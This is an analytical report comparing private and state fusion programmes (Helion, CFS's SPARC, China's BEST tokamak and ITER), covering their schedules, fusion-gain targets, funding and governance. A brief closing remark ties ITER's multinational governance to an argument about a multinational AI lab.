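Two academic papers published in 2026 question whether Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas, a plasma physicist who acknowledges that he is pessimistic about fusion companies in general, calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner, also a plasma physicist, found that Helion probably cannot keep the nuclei much hotter than the electrons in a power plant, as its design assumes. Helion replied on its website that it can recover electricity much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. Helion publishes much less about its research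 than its competitors do, so outsiders have little information to check its reply against.

Helion's margin for generating surplus electricity seems narrow. Its chief executive, David Kirtley, said that halving the electricity lost in the machine's power electronics could double its output, according to *Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Helion puts those losses at 5 to 10% of the electricity passing through the components, so halving them would save 2.5 to 5 units of every 100. If that doubles the output, the output without the improvement would be only 2.5 to 5 units, and a shortfall of a few per cent elsewhere in the cycle would leave nothing to sell. The improved components will not be ready in time for Orion.

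In June 2026, about eighteen months after its target date for net electricity had passed, Helion still raised another $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). Published totals for Helion's funding differ widely, from $1.5 billion (Neuhauser) to more than $3.2 billion (the iXBT report). In October the US Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to give Helion up to $175 million and CFS up to $85 million for semiconductor research, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. Because that money is for chips, it is weak evidence about either company's reactor.

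### Older firms, newer firms and a tape supplier

General Fusion, in Vancouver, compresses its plasma mechanically. It has spent 24 years on prototypes, according to *The World Is Racing to Bottle a Star*, a promotional article from USA News Group. Its current machine, LM26, is running, and in July 2026 the company became the first fusion developer with publicly traded shares. The company is older than the ITER organisation but has not reached a Q above 1, so private ownership alone does not make a fusion project fast.

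Thea Energy, an American company founded in 2022, is developing a stellarator, a type of machine that normally requires magnets with complicated three-dimensional shapes. Thea's design instead uses 12 large flat coils and about 300 small magnets that operators can adjust individually. The company has built and tested full-size examples of the small magnets and is now testing a large coil with MIT, according to *300 маленьких магнитов и 12 больших* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Department of Energy certified the early design of Thea's planned power plant after a review by independent experts. Thea aims to have a working plant by 2035. So far it has delivered components and a reviewed design, which is about where CFS stood in 2021.

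Among magnet companies outside the United States, Fujikura in Japan has the most solid record. It makes REBCO tape and has never promised a reactor. Its tape is already in SPARC's magnets, and CFS has since placed another order, the largest of its kind. In France, Renaissance Fusion planned to open a pilot line for superconducting tape in 2026, as a step towards its own stellarator. That promise is modest, but anyone can check it within a year, unlike a promise to build a power plant in the 2030s.

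### Why the visible companies are a selected sample

An International Atomic Energy Agency database listed 66 private fusion projects and 116 public ones in February 2026, Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports. Of the private projects, 35 were in the United States, 15 in Europe, seven in China and four in Japan. Only a handful appear regularly in the news. Journalists write about companies that raise money, sign customers or announce records, while companies that run out of money usually stop making announcements. A list of current projects also leaves out companies that have closed, so nobody can use it to work out what share of private efforts succeed.

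Picking out the earliest dates introduces a further bias, even if every company is honest. Suppose all 66 projects would reach some milestone in 2035, and each company's sincere estimate is off by a random amount, typically three years either way. The average estimate would be right, but the earliest would be 2028, about seven years too soon, and the company that made it would get the headlines. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more companies there are, the more over-optimistic the earliest promise is likely to be.

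Fundraising pushes dates earlier still. Neuhauser writes that Helion's bold claims helped it raise money. Michl Binderbauer, who runs the American fusion company TAE Technologies, told Physics Today in 2021 that CFS's success would move fusion from something "maybe in 30 years" away to something institutional investors could support because they could see it coming sooner. A company that gives a cautious date has to compete for the same investors. Gauss Fusion in Germany says it could build a one-gigawatt stellarator by 2045. Proxima Fusion, also German, is aiming for net energy gain in the early 2030s, according to UA.News' *Proxima aims to be first to launch pilot fusion plant*.

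Investors reward results as well as promises. CFS's $1.8 billion round closed within three months of the magnet test, and Shankland credits the test with making it possible. But investors seem to penalize missed dates only lightly, judging by Helion's latest valuation.

Whether anyone will beat ITER to a Q above 1 depends only on the fastest rival, and CFS's hardware is a better guide than its schedule. But CFS alone can't show whether private companies build fusion machines faster than governments do, because it is the best funded of dozens of firms and was chosen as an example for its lead. A fair comparison would include General Fusion, now 24 years old, and the companies that no longer exist.

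## China's fusion programme and the BEST tokamak

The second rival to ITER is a Chinese state research institute, the Institute of Plasma Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ASIPP), in the eastern city of Hefei. It is building a tokamak called BEST (Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak). Most news about BEST comes from Chinese state media, which have an incentive to report progress. But European physicists have visited the site, seen some of the work and helped plan the experiments.

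### From EAST to a demonstration reactor

ASIPP says it has had four generations of tokamaks since 1978. The latest is the Experimental Advanced Superconducting Tokamak (EAST), which the institute describes as the first with a full set of superconducting magnets and a non-circular plasma. In January 2025 EAST held a high-confinement plasma at 104 million °C for 1,066 seconds, according to China Daily. ITER's planned pulse at a Q of 10 is 400 seconds.

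Yicai Global's *China Invites Global Researchers to Join Next-Gen Fusion Projects* called this run "sustained burning", but it was not what physicists call a burning plasma. EAST does not use tritium, so its plasma releases very little fusion energy and depends almost entirely on outside heating. The run showed that operators can control a hot plasma for nearly 18 minutes, which SPARC's ten-second pulses cannot test, but it gave no information about Q.

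EAST is also far too small to test full-size reactor parts. ASIPP is building the Comprehensive Research Facility for Fusion Technology (CRAFT) in Hefei to test them. Its 14 main subsystems develop components for BEST and the reactor that will follow it.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that two CRAFT magnets passed full-load tests in July 2026. One is a central solenoid coil made of high-temperature superconductor, and the other is a D-shaped main coil that weighs 582 tonnes and stands 21 metres tall, 1.3 times the size of ITER's equivalent. The main coil cannot be part of BEST, although the magazine presented both magnets that way. A full set of 16 would weigh about 9,300 tonnes, while BEST's base is designed for just over 6,000 tonnes, and the set would produce a field of 6.5 T rather than BEST's 6.15 T. The coil is almost certainly a prototype for the reactor after BEST. The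 test is therefore good evidence of what ASIPP can manufacture, but weak evidence of how close BEST is to completion.

That next reactor is the Chinese Fusion Engineering Demo Reactor (CFEDR), a pilot plant that would generate electricity. Some reports still use the name of an earlier design, CFETR. Commercial Fusion, a trade newsletter, describes a diagram in BEST's research plan that places BEST between EAST and CFEDR, with power plants of a gigawatt or more to follow. It also shows CRAFT supplying technology and ITER supplying knowledge.

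### Who runs the programme and what it costs

ASIPP leads BEST and also runs EAST and CRAFT. It has more than 700 staff, 500 graduate students and over 300 contract employees, and it lists more than 20 high-technology companies within its organisation. BEST is also affiliated with the Institute of Energy at the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, also known as the Anhui Energy Laboratory. The engineers who presented BEST at a 2025 workshop listed this institute as their employer.

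The best available spending figure covers the whole country. UKAEA, the British government's fusion research body, cites an estimate that China invested $6.5 billion in advanced fusion facilities and technologies between 2023 and 2025, or a little over $2 billion a year. CFS says its $4 billion is 30% of the fusion industry's capital. If so, the world's fusion companies have raised about $13 billion in total, about twice China's estimated spending over those three years.

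The estimate has a wide margin of error. It does not separate BEST from CRAFT or from work elsewhere in China, and outsiders have to decide which spending by provinces and state-owned companies to count. Converting yuan to dollars at market rates probably also understates what the money buys, because construction and skilled labour cost less in China. The figure shows that China spends heavily on fusion, but it can't be used to compare the price of BEST with that of SPARC or ITER.

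### BEST's timetable

Yan and Kong (2025), in *Overview and updates of the Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak (BEST)*, report that the team finished the physics design about three years earlier and has fixed the main parameters. They say work on the campus began on 30 June 2023, but Yicai Global gives January 2023. Crews installed the first key component, the base of the cryostat, from 28 September to 1 October 2025 (Ye and Zhao (2025), in *Compact Fusion Device Reaches Milestone with Installation of Key Component*). The cryostat is the vacuum container that insulates the cold magnets.

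In October 2026 the state-run newspaper Global Times, citing the national broadcaster CCTV, reported that assembly of BEST was more than half complete. Engineers had just begun what the report called the most critical task, fitting the vacuum vessel, a thermal shield and the main magnets inside one another and then installing the internal parts. They expect to finish construction at the end of 2027 and to demonstrate power generation from deuterium-tritium fusion around 2030.

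The planned completion date has been the end of 2027 since at least June 2025, when Yan and Kong gave the same date. If assembly took a year to pass the halfway mark, the same pace would finish it in about October 2027, so the date is plausible. But "more than half" is the builder's own estimate, as is CFS's percentage for SPARC, and the hardest step has only started.

EUROfusion (2025) gives 2027 as the target for first plasma as well, which leaves almost no time between the end of construction and the first pulse. Engineers normally have to pump out the vessel, cool the magnets and test them at full current before trying to make a plasma, so 2028 seems more likely.

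D-T operation around 2030 would then come two or three years after first plasma. JET ran for about eight years before it used tritium and TFTR for eleven, while CFS plans to reach a Q above 1 within months of first plasma. BEST will be ASIPP's first D-T machine. Song Yuntao, who heads the institute, has told reporters that his team "has fully mastered key technologies". He was more cautious at the launch of the research plan, when, according to the state news agency Xinhua, he called BEST a step into uncharted territory with major engineering and physics challenges.

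### Which fusion gain BEST is aiming for

Published targets for BEST's Q range from "at least 1" to "more than 5", which has led to contradictory reports. The targets mostly describe different ways of running the same machine.

| Date | Target | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Q of at least 1 | Steady-state operation |
| Early 2025 | Q above 1 for more than 100 seconds | First milestone for the joint European and Chinese planning team |
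| June 2025 | Q of 1 to 5, with 20 to 200 MW of fusion power | The machine's whole operating range |
| November 2025 | Q above 5 | Burning-plasma experiments, in the announcement of the research plan |
| August 2026 | Q of 5 | The headline target in the trade press |

The lowest figure comes from the most demanding kind of pulse, in which the machine runs continuously. It cannot then rely on its central solenoid and needs another source of plasma current. *Self-consistent integrated modeling for the Q≥1 steady-state mission of the Burning Experimental* (2022) simulated two ways of providing this current on BEST, both with the goal of a Q of at least 1. One uses a dense plasma that generates most of its own current because its pressure falls steeply towards the edge. The other uses a thinner plasma, in which beams and waves can drive a current more efficiently.

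Steady-state plasmas usually carry less current, which worsens confinement. BEST's design current runs from 4 to 7 million amperes. By the formula CFS used for SPARC, a plasma at 7 million amperes would hold its heat about 1.7 times as long as one at 4 million, all else being equal. So it is reasonable to expect a Q near 1 in long steady pulses and near 5 in shorter pulses at full current.

The upper target matters because BEST is named after the burning plasma it was designed to study, which begins at a Q of 5. BEST could comfortably beat breakeven and set a tokamak record without reaching that level. At a Q of 5, outside heating would still supply half the heat, so the plasma would not be "self-sustaining", the term Nuclear Engineering International uses.

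The Q of "more than 5" in the November announcement is slightly above the team's own range. It is best read as the threshold for burning-plasma research, which BEST would reach only at its peak performance. The initial milestone that EUROfusion and ASIPP chose for planning, a Q above 1 for more than 100 seconds, is a better guide to what the physicists expect first.

A rough calculation supports BEST's stated power range of 20 to 200 MW. Its major radius of 3.6 m and minor radius of 1.1 m give a plasma of about 155 cubic metres, less than a fifth of ITER's volume. Its field is 16% stronger than ITER's, so at equal beta it would release about 1.8 times as much power per cubic metre. That gives roughly 170 MW, towards the top of the range.

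BEST relies on strong magnets more than ITER does but less than SPARC. Its minor radius multiplied by its field, the measure of how well a plasma can hold its heat, is 6.8 T·m, almost the same as SPARC's 7 T·m. But SPARC's field is twice as strong and can hold up to four times the pressure, which helps explain why SPARC's designers predict a much higher Q from a plasma an eighth of the size.

### What the electricity demonstration would show

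Xinhua's *China accelerates nuclear fusion engineering, targeting power generation demonstration by 2030* (2026) reports that the project hopes to light the "first nuclear-fusion-powered lamp" around 2030. Engineers would have to capture fusion heat and use it to run a generator, which nobody has done with a tokamak. ITER will have no turbines to generate electricity.

Yan and Kong list testing blanket modules as one of BEST's tasks. A blanket is the layer of a reactor's wall that stops neutrons, collects their heat and breeds tritium from lithium. Yan and Kong also want BEST to produce, extract and reuse tritium while it is running. A power plant would need to do both, so a working demonstration would be useful even if its output were tiny.

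BEST would not produce net electricity. If it reached a Q of 5 with 200 MW of fusion power, and engineers captured all the heat, turbines would generate about 80 MW on the assumptions used earlier for ITER. The plasma would need 40 MW of heating, and the heating systems would draw about 100 MW to deliver it. The magnets, pumps and refrigerators would draw more power. At the bottom of the range, with 20 MW of fusion power and a Q of 1, the turbines would generate 8 MW and the heating systems would draw 50 MW. Actual output would be lower still, because a few test modules would cover only a small part of the wall.

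A commercial plant has to sell more electricity than it buys, and BEST would be a large net consumer. Global Times was therefore wrong to report that the experiment would verify the feasibility of commercial power generation. BEST's aim is much closer to Helion's revised goal for Polaris, "demonstrating electricity from fusion", than to the 400 MW of net electricity that CFS wants from ARC. CFEDR is the Chinese machine that would have to produce net electricity.

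### Why BEST is going up quickly

If BEST is complete at the end of 2027, it will have taken four and a half years to build. SPARC, which CFS began building in late 2021, will have taken between five and six years if it starts operating in 2027. People who follow the Chinese programme usually credit its speed to a single institute in charge, nearby suppliers, overlapping stages of work and steady funding. Each explanation has some documentary support, but some have more than others.

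ASIPP's control of the main machines is well documented. It ran EAST, leads BEST and develops the components at CRAFT, so its engineers can carry experience from one machine to the next without negotiating between organisations. The Institute of Energy also has a part in BEST, but both institutes are in Hefei and neither needs a foreign government's consent to change a design. It is harder to say how much time this saves, because CFS also controls its own project, and so does General Fusion, which has been much slower.

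There is strong evidence that the suppliers are Chinese, but weaker evidence that they are nearby. Song told Nuclear Engineering International that the steel, insulation and superconductor in the 582-tonne CRAFT coil are all Chinese, though he was not describing every part of BEST. Officials say that China can now produce all the core technologies itself. Domestic suppliers avoid delays from foreign export controls and customs, but they may still be a thousand kilometres away. The coil took six years to develop, so some of BEST's apparent speed comes from work that ASIPP did before or alongside the four and a half years of construction.

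The stages of the project overlapped. Crews installed the cryostat base a year before the official handover of the campus in October 2026, and by the handover they had finished more than half of the assembly. ASIPP was still building CRAFT while it built BEST, and it has tested a coil of the size CFEDR needs before BEST has run. But the team settled the physics design and main parameters before construction began. This may have mattered as much as the overlap, since late design changes are expensive once factories have started making parts.

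Overlapping work carries a risk that will show up only after 2027. In September 2026 ASIPP called for research on problems it considers open. One is that plasmas in tokamaks around the world tend to lose heat faster at high density, and the institute says there is no effective remedy yet. Others are how to burn a larger share of the fuel, how to stop tritium escaping through a reactor's ports, and how to protect high-temperature superconducting magnets that suddenly stop superconducting. The whole field shares these problems, and SPARC faces several of them. But a team that builds first and solves them later may have to modify a finished, and eventually radioactive, machine.

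The main evidence that funding has been steady is the programme's continuity. ASIPP has moved from one tokamak to the next for nearly half a century, and Sixth Tone, a state-owned Shanghai outlet, reports that China has increased its spending on large science projects since 2018. The official recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 national plan name fusion among the technologies to accelerate. This points to reliable political support, but without annual budgets for BEST, outsiders cannot check whether the money arrived on time each year.

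BEST is also less than a fifth of ITER's size, and its designers fixed its parameters about two decades after the parties approved ITER's. Any competent builder should finish a smaller, newer machine sooner, however its country organises research, so BEST's speed is only partial evidence about the effect of national control.

### What China owes to ITER and Europe

ITER divides manufacturing among its members so that each learns how to build a reactor, and this appears to have worked for China. ASIPP made one of ITER's six large ring-shaped outer magnets under a contract with the European Union's ITER agency, and a few years later it was testing a main coil larger than ITER's. Nobody can say how much of that skill ASIPP would have developed anyway, since it had already built EAST's superconducting magnets, but ITER and China's own programme clearly share people and methods.

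China has also contributed knowledge to ITER. *Development of High-β Scenarios towards High-Q on EAST in Support of ITER*, by the EAST team, presents the 1,066-second run and an earlier set of repeatable 403-second runs as groundwork for steady-state operation at ITER. The team did this work as part of an international programme that also includes tokamaks in Germany, the United States, South Korea and France.

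European physicists then helped to plan BEST's research. EUROfusion and ASIPP began drafting the plan in early 2025. Their teams worked through the machine's heating, turbulence, exhaust, disruptions and safety, and released the plan of nearly 200 pages in Hefei on 24 November 2025. EUROfusion's *Europe and China Strengthen Ties for Fusion Future* attributes the partnership to "decades of cooperation within ITER", and the official in charge of EUROfusion's ITER physics says that BEST will help to prepare for ITER.

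*Hefei Launches New Program to Advance Burning Plasma Fusion Research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that on the day of the launch, the ITER Organization joined European and other institutes in signing the Hefei Fusion Declaration, a statement in favour of wider cooperation. ITER, which BEST is supposedly overtaking, thus endorsed the programme, though The Star's *Amid global fusion energy race, Europe's top nuclear minds are betting on China* (2025) presented the launch as part of a race against SPARC.

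BEST's European partners help plan its experiments and will help run some of them under a joint management plan, but they do not own the machine, and no announcement gives them a say over its suppliers or construction schedule. China has kept construction under national control and opened the research to others, whereas ITER's members share both. If BEST reaches a Q above 1 first, that will be stronger evidence against building a machine jointly than against doing the science jointly. EUROfusion still treats BEST as an opportunity, and in June 2026 it held a session, *Scientific Role of BEST* (2026), on how European researchers could make the most of it.

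## What overtaking ITER would mean, and who is ahead

European physicists can treat BEST as a help to ITER while newspapers treat it as a rival, partly because "overtaking" has no agreed meaning. SPARC or BEST could beat ITER to one result and never attempt another. The argument about ITER mixes up five results:

- Earlier first plasma. A rival holds some plasma before ITER does. This would show that its builders worked faster, but it would reveal little about fusion output.
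- Earlier Q above 1. A rival passes breakeven, as CFS and the Hefei institute both hope to do.
- Earlier high gain held for minutes. A rival keeps a burning plasma (a Q of 5 or more) going long enough for the wall, the exhaust and the fuel systems to settle into steady operation. ITER exists mainly to do this.
- Earlier net electricity. A rival generates more power than its whole plant uses. ITER was not designed for this, so the real competitors here are the demonstration plants meant to follow it.
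- Making ITER's results unnecessary. Companies or governments build working power plants without waiting for ITER's data. A rival could beat ITER to a Q above 1 and still fail at this.

### How ITER's schedule changed

ITER's original target for first plasma was 2018. In 2016 the ITER Council, where the seven members meet, delayed it to 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The current plan, Baseline 2024, delayed it again and rearranged the steps that follow.

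| Milestone | 2016 plan | Baseline 2024 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma | 2025 | 2034, as the start of research operations | 9 years |
| Deuterium-deuterium fusion | – | 2035 | – |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Start of D-T operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |
| Q of at least 10 | – | 2044 | – |

The nine-year delay to first plasma overstates how far ITER has slipped. The plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test at 100,000 amperes, while the new research phase will work up to 15 million. The organisation therefore argues that the two start dates are not directly comparable, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. Deuterium-tritium (D-T) operation means the same thing in both plans, so its four-year delay is a fairer measure. Defective parts and the pandemic caused some of the slippage, but ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi,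 said in 2023 that the project would have missed its 2025 date even without them.

According to Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, crews are due to close the cryostat in 2033 and then spend 18 months, including six months of contingency, cooling the magnets and testing the whole machine. If they close it at the end of 2033, they can make a plasma in 2034 only if they don't use the contingency. The first research phase will use hydrogen and deuterium and end with hydrogen plasma at full field and full current. During this phase, a temporary tungsten wall without water cooling will line the vessel, so that a disruption cannot cause a water leak.

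ITER will then install its permanent wall and the remaining systems, and run five experimental campaigns. The first will focus on hydrogen. The second aims for at least 100 megawatts (MW) of fusion power for 50 seconds, and the third for 500 MW at a Q of 10, also for 50 seconds. The remaining campaigns aim to hold that power for 300 seconds, first once and then repeatedly. Barabaschi gives 2044 as the date for a Q of 10 without specifying the length of the burn, so the 300-second burn may come a little later.

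Baseline 2024 gives no date for a Q above 1, because ITER should pass that level on the way to a Q of 10. The most likely time is the campaign that aims for 100 MW of fusion power, since the machine will have roughly 100 MW of heating. That suggests the early 2040s.

### The machine at the end of 2026

ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that the last one reached the site in October 2026. Before lowering a sector into the pit, crews combine it with its thermal shield and two of the main magnets to make a module.

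ITER has installed seven of its tokamak's nine modules and expects to install the last two by early spring 2027. Crews lowered the seventh on 25 and 26 November, and it was the first that had to fit between two others. With its lifting gear, it weighed about 1,400 tonnes, and it had less than 5 centimetres of clearance on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

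The work has sped up considerably. Assembling and installing a module took 18 months in 2021. Barabaschi says the first two modules after work restarted in 2024 took 7.5 and 6.5 months. The seventh took about 5.3 months, according to IT之家's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三*, a Chinese report based on an account by the state nuclear company whose consortium led the lift. The two remaining modules may take longer because they are the only ones with an irregular shape.

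World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that ITER was almost six months ahead of schedule when the sixth module was installed. That schedule was only two years old, and managers wrote it after seeing the defects. Early in 2026, Techniques de l'Ingénieur reported that ITER aimed to install all nine modules by the end of the year, so it has probably missed a more ambitious target even though it is ahead of its official schedule.

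ITER is also further from completion than seven modules out of nine suggests. Crews still have to weld the sectors together, which requires the French nuclear regulator's authorisation, and then fit 440 shielding blocks, 54 divertor sections, 18 kilometres of cable and about a thousand sensors inside the vessel. Some members are still making their parts. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) puts the American share at just over 54% complete, with heating, vacuum, cooling and diagnostic systems in production. Even if ITER stays on schedule, it won't close the cryostat for about seven years.

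### ITER, SPARC and BEST side by side

The entries for the three machines below are all plans, and none of the machines has made a plasma. The last column gives the closest result anyone has achieved.

| Result | ITER | SPARC | BEST | Achieved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma | 2034 | 2027 | End of 2027, more likely 2028 | Many older tokamaks |
| Q above 1 | Early 2040s (estimate); 100 MW for 50 s | 2027 (company target); goal Q above 2, prediction Q of 11 with 140 MW for 10 s | About 2030; Q above 1 for over 100 s; 20 MW or more | No tokamak; JET reached 0.67 with 16 MW |
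| High gain held for minutes | 2044 or soon after; Q of 10, 500 MW, 300 s | Not planned; 10 s at full power | After 2030; peak target Q of 5 with up to 200 MW, duration unclear | Nobody; EAST ran for 1,066 s with almost no fusion power |
| Net electricity | Not planned | Not planned; CFS's later ARC plant aims for 400 MW in the early 2030s | Not planned; small demonstration around 2030 | Nobody |
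| ITER's results unnecessary | – | If SPARC's data suffice to build ARC | If BEST's data suffice to build CFEDR, China's pilot plant | Nobody has built a fusion power plant |

SPARC and BEST are scheduled to reach first plasma about seven years before ITER, and a Q above 1 at least ten years before it. They are therefore probably overtaking ITER, in the sense of reaching a Q above 1 first, though nobody has done so yet.

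SPARC and ITER were both once due to start in 2025. SPARC has slipped by about two years and ITER by nine, though these delays measure different things. Comparing delays makes ITER look worse than comparing the dates alone, because it takes into account that both builders' forecasts were wrong.

Neither SPARC nor BEST is on course to match ITER's main experiment, but ARC, CFS's later plant, could. Its designers predict a gain of around 40 in long pulses, so if ARC keeps to its current schedule, it would sustain high gain for minutes before ITER does and produce net electricity at the same time. ARC is not fully funded, though, and its design depends on a machine that hasn't run yet, so its planned date is much weaker evidence than SPARC's.

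### Three hard cases

If SPARC reached a Q of 2 for ten seconds in 2028, CFS would have beaten ITER to a Q above 1 by more than a decade, and a headline saying a private company had overtaken ITER would be fair. With SPARC's 25 MW of radio-frequency heating, the plasma would release about 50 MW of fusion power, or 500 megajoules over the pulse. ITER's 300-second burn would release 300 times as much. Helium nuclei would supply about 29% of SPARC's heating, more than double the share in any earlier tokamak but well short of the half needed for a burning plasma.

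Ten seconds is long enough to show that the heat balance in SPARC's plasma is more than a transient. At its design point, the plasma would store about 21 megajoules of heat and lose about 41 MW, which gives a confinement time of roughly half a second, about a twentieth of the ten seconds. But ten seconds is too short to show how well the machine removes exhaust heat and spent fuel over many minutes.

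The same result could also be bad news for ARC. SPARC's designers expect a Q above 2 even with a confinement factor (H) of 0.7, but ARC's design assumes 0.9. If SPARC could reach no more than a Q of 2 at full field, CFS would have overtaken ITER on net gain but would need to redesign its power plant. A Q of 2 in an early pulse at reduced field would be much more encouraging.

If BEST lights its lamp in 2030 but uses more electricity than it makes, that would be a first for a tokamak but not one of the five results. A machine with a Q below 1 could do the same, because a module in the wall can collect heat from neutrons even if the plasma releases less power than it receives. Lighting the lamp would therefore be weaker evidence of the plasma's performance than a measured Q.

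In the third case, the rivals slip by five years, which is quite possible given how often fusion dates move. SPARC would start in 2032, two years before ITER, and BEST would reach first plasma in about 2033, so their lead in first plasma would almost disappear. They would still be well ahead on net gain, which SPARC would reach in about 2032 and BEST in about 2035, while ITER's D-T phase starts in 2039. ARC would move to the late 2030s, still some years before ITER's target date for a Q of 10.

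A five-year slip would make the biggest difference to whether anyone still needs ITER's results. A power plant that opens in 2032 cannot use ITER's findings on burning plasmas, but if the first plant opens in 2038, its successor could.

### Why ITER says its experiments are still needed

Barabaschi calls ITER's objectives "indispensable for fusion and achievable only by ITER". He runs the project, so he has an interest in saying this, but most of his reasons are technical and can be checked.

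The first concerns how long the plasma stays at high power. After the 300-second burns, ITER plans a further phase with pulses of 1,000 and 3,000 seconds at a Q of at least 5. The published plans for SPARC and BEST include no pulses that long at that much fusion power. Long pulses matter because a wall that survives ten seconds of heat may still fail once it warms all the way through, and because helium from the reactions builds up in the plasma and dilutes the fuel.

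He also argues that heat exhaust gets harder as machines get smaller, because the heat lands on less surface. SPARC's designers treat exhaust heat as a serious risk too. Barabaschi would rather see engineers bring the heat flow down to a manageable level than pursue compact machines. SPARC will test part of this disagreement about power plant design long before ITER does.

ITER will be unusual in running all of a reactor's systems together, including the superconducting magnets and their refrigeration plant, remote maintenance, tritium handling and the modules that test tritium breeding. Barabaschi says a commercial plant would have to deliver power 70 to 80% of the time to compete with other sources, and that a single failed subsystem can stop the whole machine. A physics experiment that runs for ten seconds a few times a day gives little information about this kind of reliability. ITER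 would give more, with pulses planned every half hour, although it will not run like a power plant either.

Barabaschi's case is weaker on tritium breeding and neutron damage. He writes that no existing blanket design breeds enough tritium while also fitting within ITER's dimensions and surviving its full range of conditions, and that ITER's test modules can't address some of the remaining problems. He suggests building smaller fusion machines just to produce neutrons. ITER's first D-T phase will produce only about 1% of the neutrons planned for its lifetime. Its later target is a total dose of at least 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre of wall, which a power plant with a wall load of one megawatt per square metre would reach in about four months. Companies that need to know how materials hold up over years will have to test them elsewhere.

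### What ITER shares with private companies

ITER also argues that it is useful before it runs. Under its Private Sector Fusion Engagement project, the organisation and the members' Domestic Agencies share expertise with fusion companies. ITER (2026) reported that the Council praised this work in June. Project staff have spent years learning what goes wrong when very large components are manufactured, and companies can save money by avoiding the same mistakes.

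ITER's suppliers may help private companies more than its advice does. Coblentz, who still runs ITER's communications, has said that the project "maybe inadvertently" created a global supply chain for fusion, and that companies now draw on it for their designs. ENR's *ITER Magnet Milestone Tests Fusion’s Construction Supply Chain* reports his estimate that the number of fusion companies grew from perhaps five a decade earlier to about 45 in early 2025. That growth coincided with the development of ITER's supply chain, but investors' money and better superconducting tape would also explain it.

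The superconducting wire in ITER's magnets partly supports the claim. World production of niobium-tin strand was about 15 tonnes a year before ITER needed several hundred tonnes. Nine suppliers in six members' territories then made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, with output peaking at 100 tonnes a year. Anyone building a large niobium-tin magnet benefits from this new industry. CFS benefits much less because its main magnets use REBCO tape from other factories. The Council's report doesn't give the number of companies that have received help or describe what they did with it, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

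### Whether the results will come too late

The objection to ITER's case is that its experiments, even if they are the right ones, may come after engineers have designed the first power plants. ENR reports that CFS intends to start building ARC in 2027 and has already applied for a grid connection. ITER is due to produce its first D-T plasma twelve years after ARC's planned construction start and to reach a Q of 10 five years after that.

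The European Union, ITER's largest funder, pays almost half of the construction cost, but it also doesn't plan to wait for ITER. In its first fusion strategy, the European Commission proposes two new test facilities to reduce the risks of the first power plants, one for magnetic fusion and one for inertial fusion (the approach that compresses small fuel capsules). According to dpa-AFX's *European Commission Presents EU Path To Accelerate Development Of Fusion Energy*, the Commission wants the facilities running by the early 2030s. It wants the conditions for building commercial plants in place by 2034, five years before ITER is due to use tritium. The Commission says it will keep contributing to ITER, so it evidently expects some value from the project, but its strategy does not make the first European plants depend on ITER's D-T results.

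The US government also shows signs of doubt about ITER. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting American funding for ITER while the administration reassessed how the project fits into the country's fusion strategy. This is weaker evidence than Europe's plan to build something else, because a request is only an opening position and budgets get cut for many reasons.

The timing objection is convincing for plants on the current schedules, but some of ITER's useful results should arrive before 2039. In 2036 it is due to run at 15 million amperes, more than the 12 million planned for ARC, and to study how disruptions behave and how to soften them. Much of that work needs only hydrogen. A company whose plant keeps having disruptions in the late 2030s would badly want those data.

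The objection also assumes that the first plants work. If ARC runs reliably in the 2030s, engineers will learn more from it than from ITER, and ITER's long burns will mostly confirm what they already know. If SPARC's exhaust damages the divertor, or ARC's plasma loses heat faster than its designers assume, ITER's larger and gentler plasma becomes the best-tested alternative. Nobody will know which case holds until SPARC has run at full power for a while, and by then ITER's members will have paid for most of the machine.

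## How ITER is governed and how that causes delay

The argument against a multinational AI lab works only if ITER is late because seven members share control of it. They do so under a treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The treaty sets up a central ITER Organization that designs and assembles the machine, a Domestic Agency for each member to buy its share of the parts, and the Council.

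### The Council, the central team and the agencies

Each member sends up to four representatives to the Council, which normally meets twice a year. Twelve kinds of decision need unanimity, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, the main management structure and any change to the cost shares. The members must try to reach consensus on everything else, and they vote if they can't.

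The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) includes the negotiators' draft voting rules, which give Europe three votes during construction and each other member one. A proposal needs six of the nine votes to pass. Europe cannot block a proposal alone, but it can with any one partner, and any four other members can block one without Europe. On paper, then, a majority can overrule a reluctant member on routine matters.

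The director-general runs the ITER Organization, whose staff may not take instructions from any government. The organisation controls the design, assembles the machine and is ultimately responsible for its quality. But the negotiators gave it only about 11% of the hardware budget to spend itself. The members supply the rest in kind, as finished components, which the negotiators divided into about 90 packages.

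Europe bears five elevenths of the construction cost and the other six members bear one eleventh each. These shares are usually published as 45.6% and 9.1%.

### Where the time goes

The negotiators split many of the difficult components among the members to spread the learning. Japan took 25% of the superconducting cable for the main D-shaped magnets. Europe, Russia and South Korea took 20% each, the United States 8% and China 7%. Europe and Japan then wind the cable into coils, and Japan makes the steel cases. Each factory has to prove its own process, and the magnets can't be finished until the slowest factory delivers.

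Splitting a component among several makers creates more ways for it to be late. If six makers each had an independent 90% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all six would do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. These numbers are invented, and a single maker with the whole order might be slower than any of the six.

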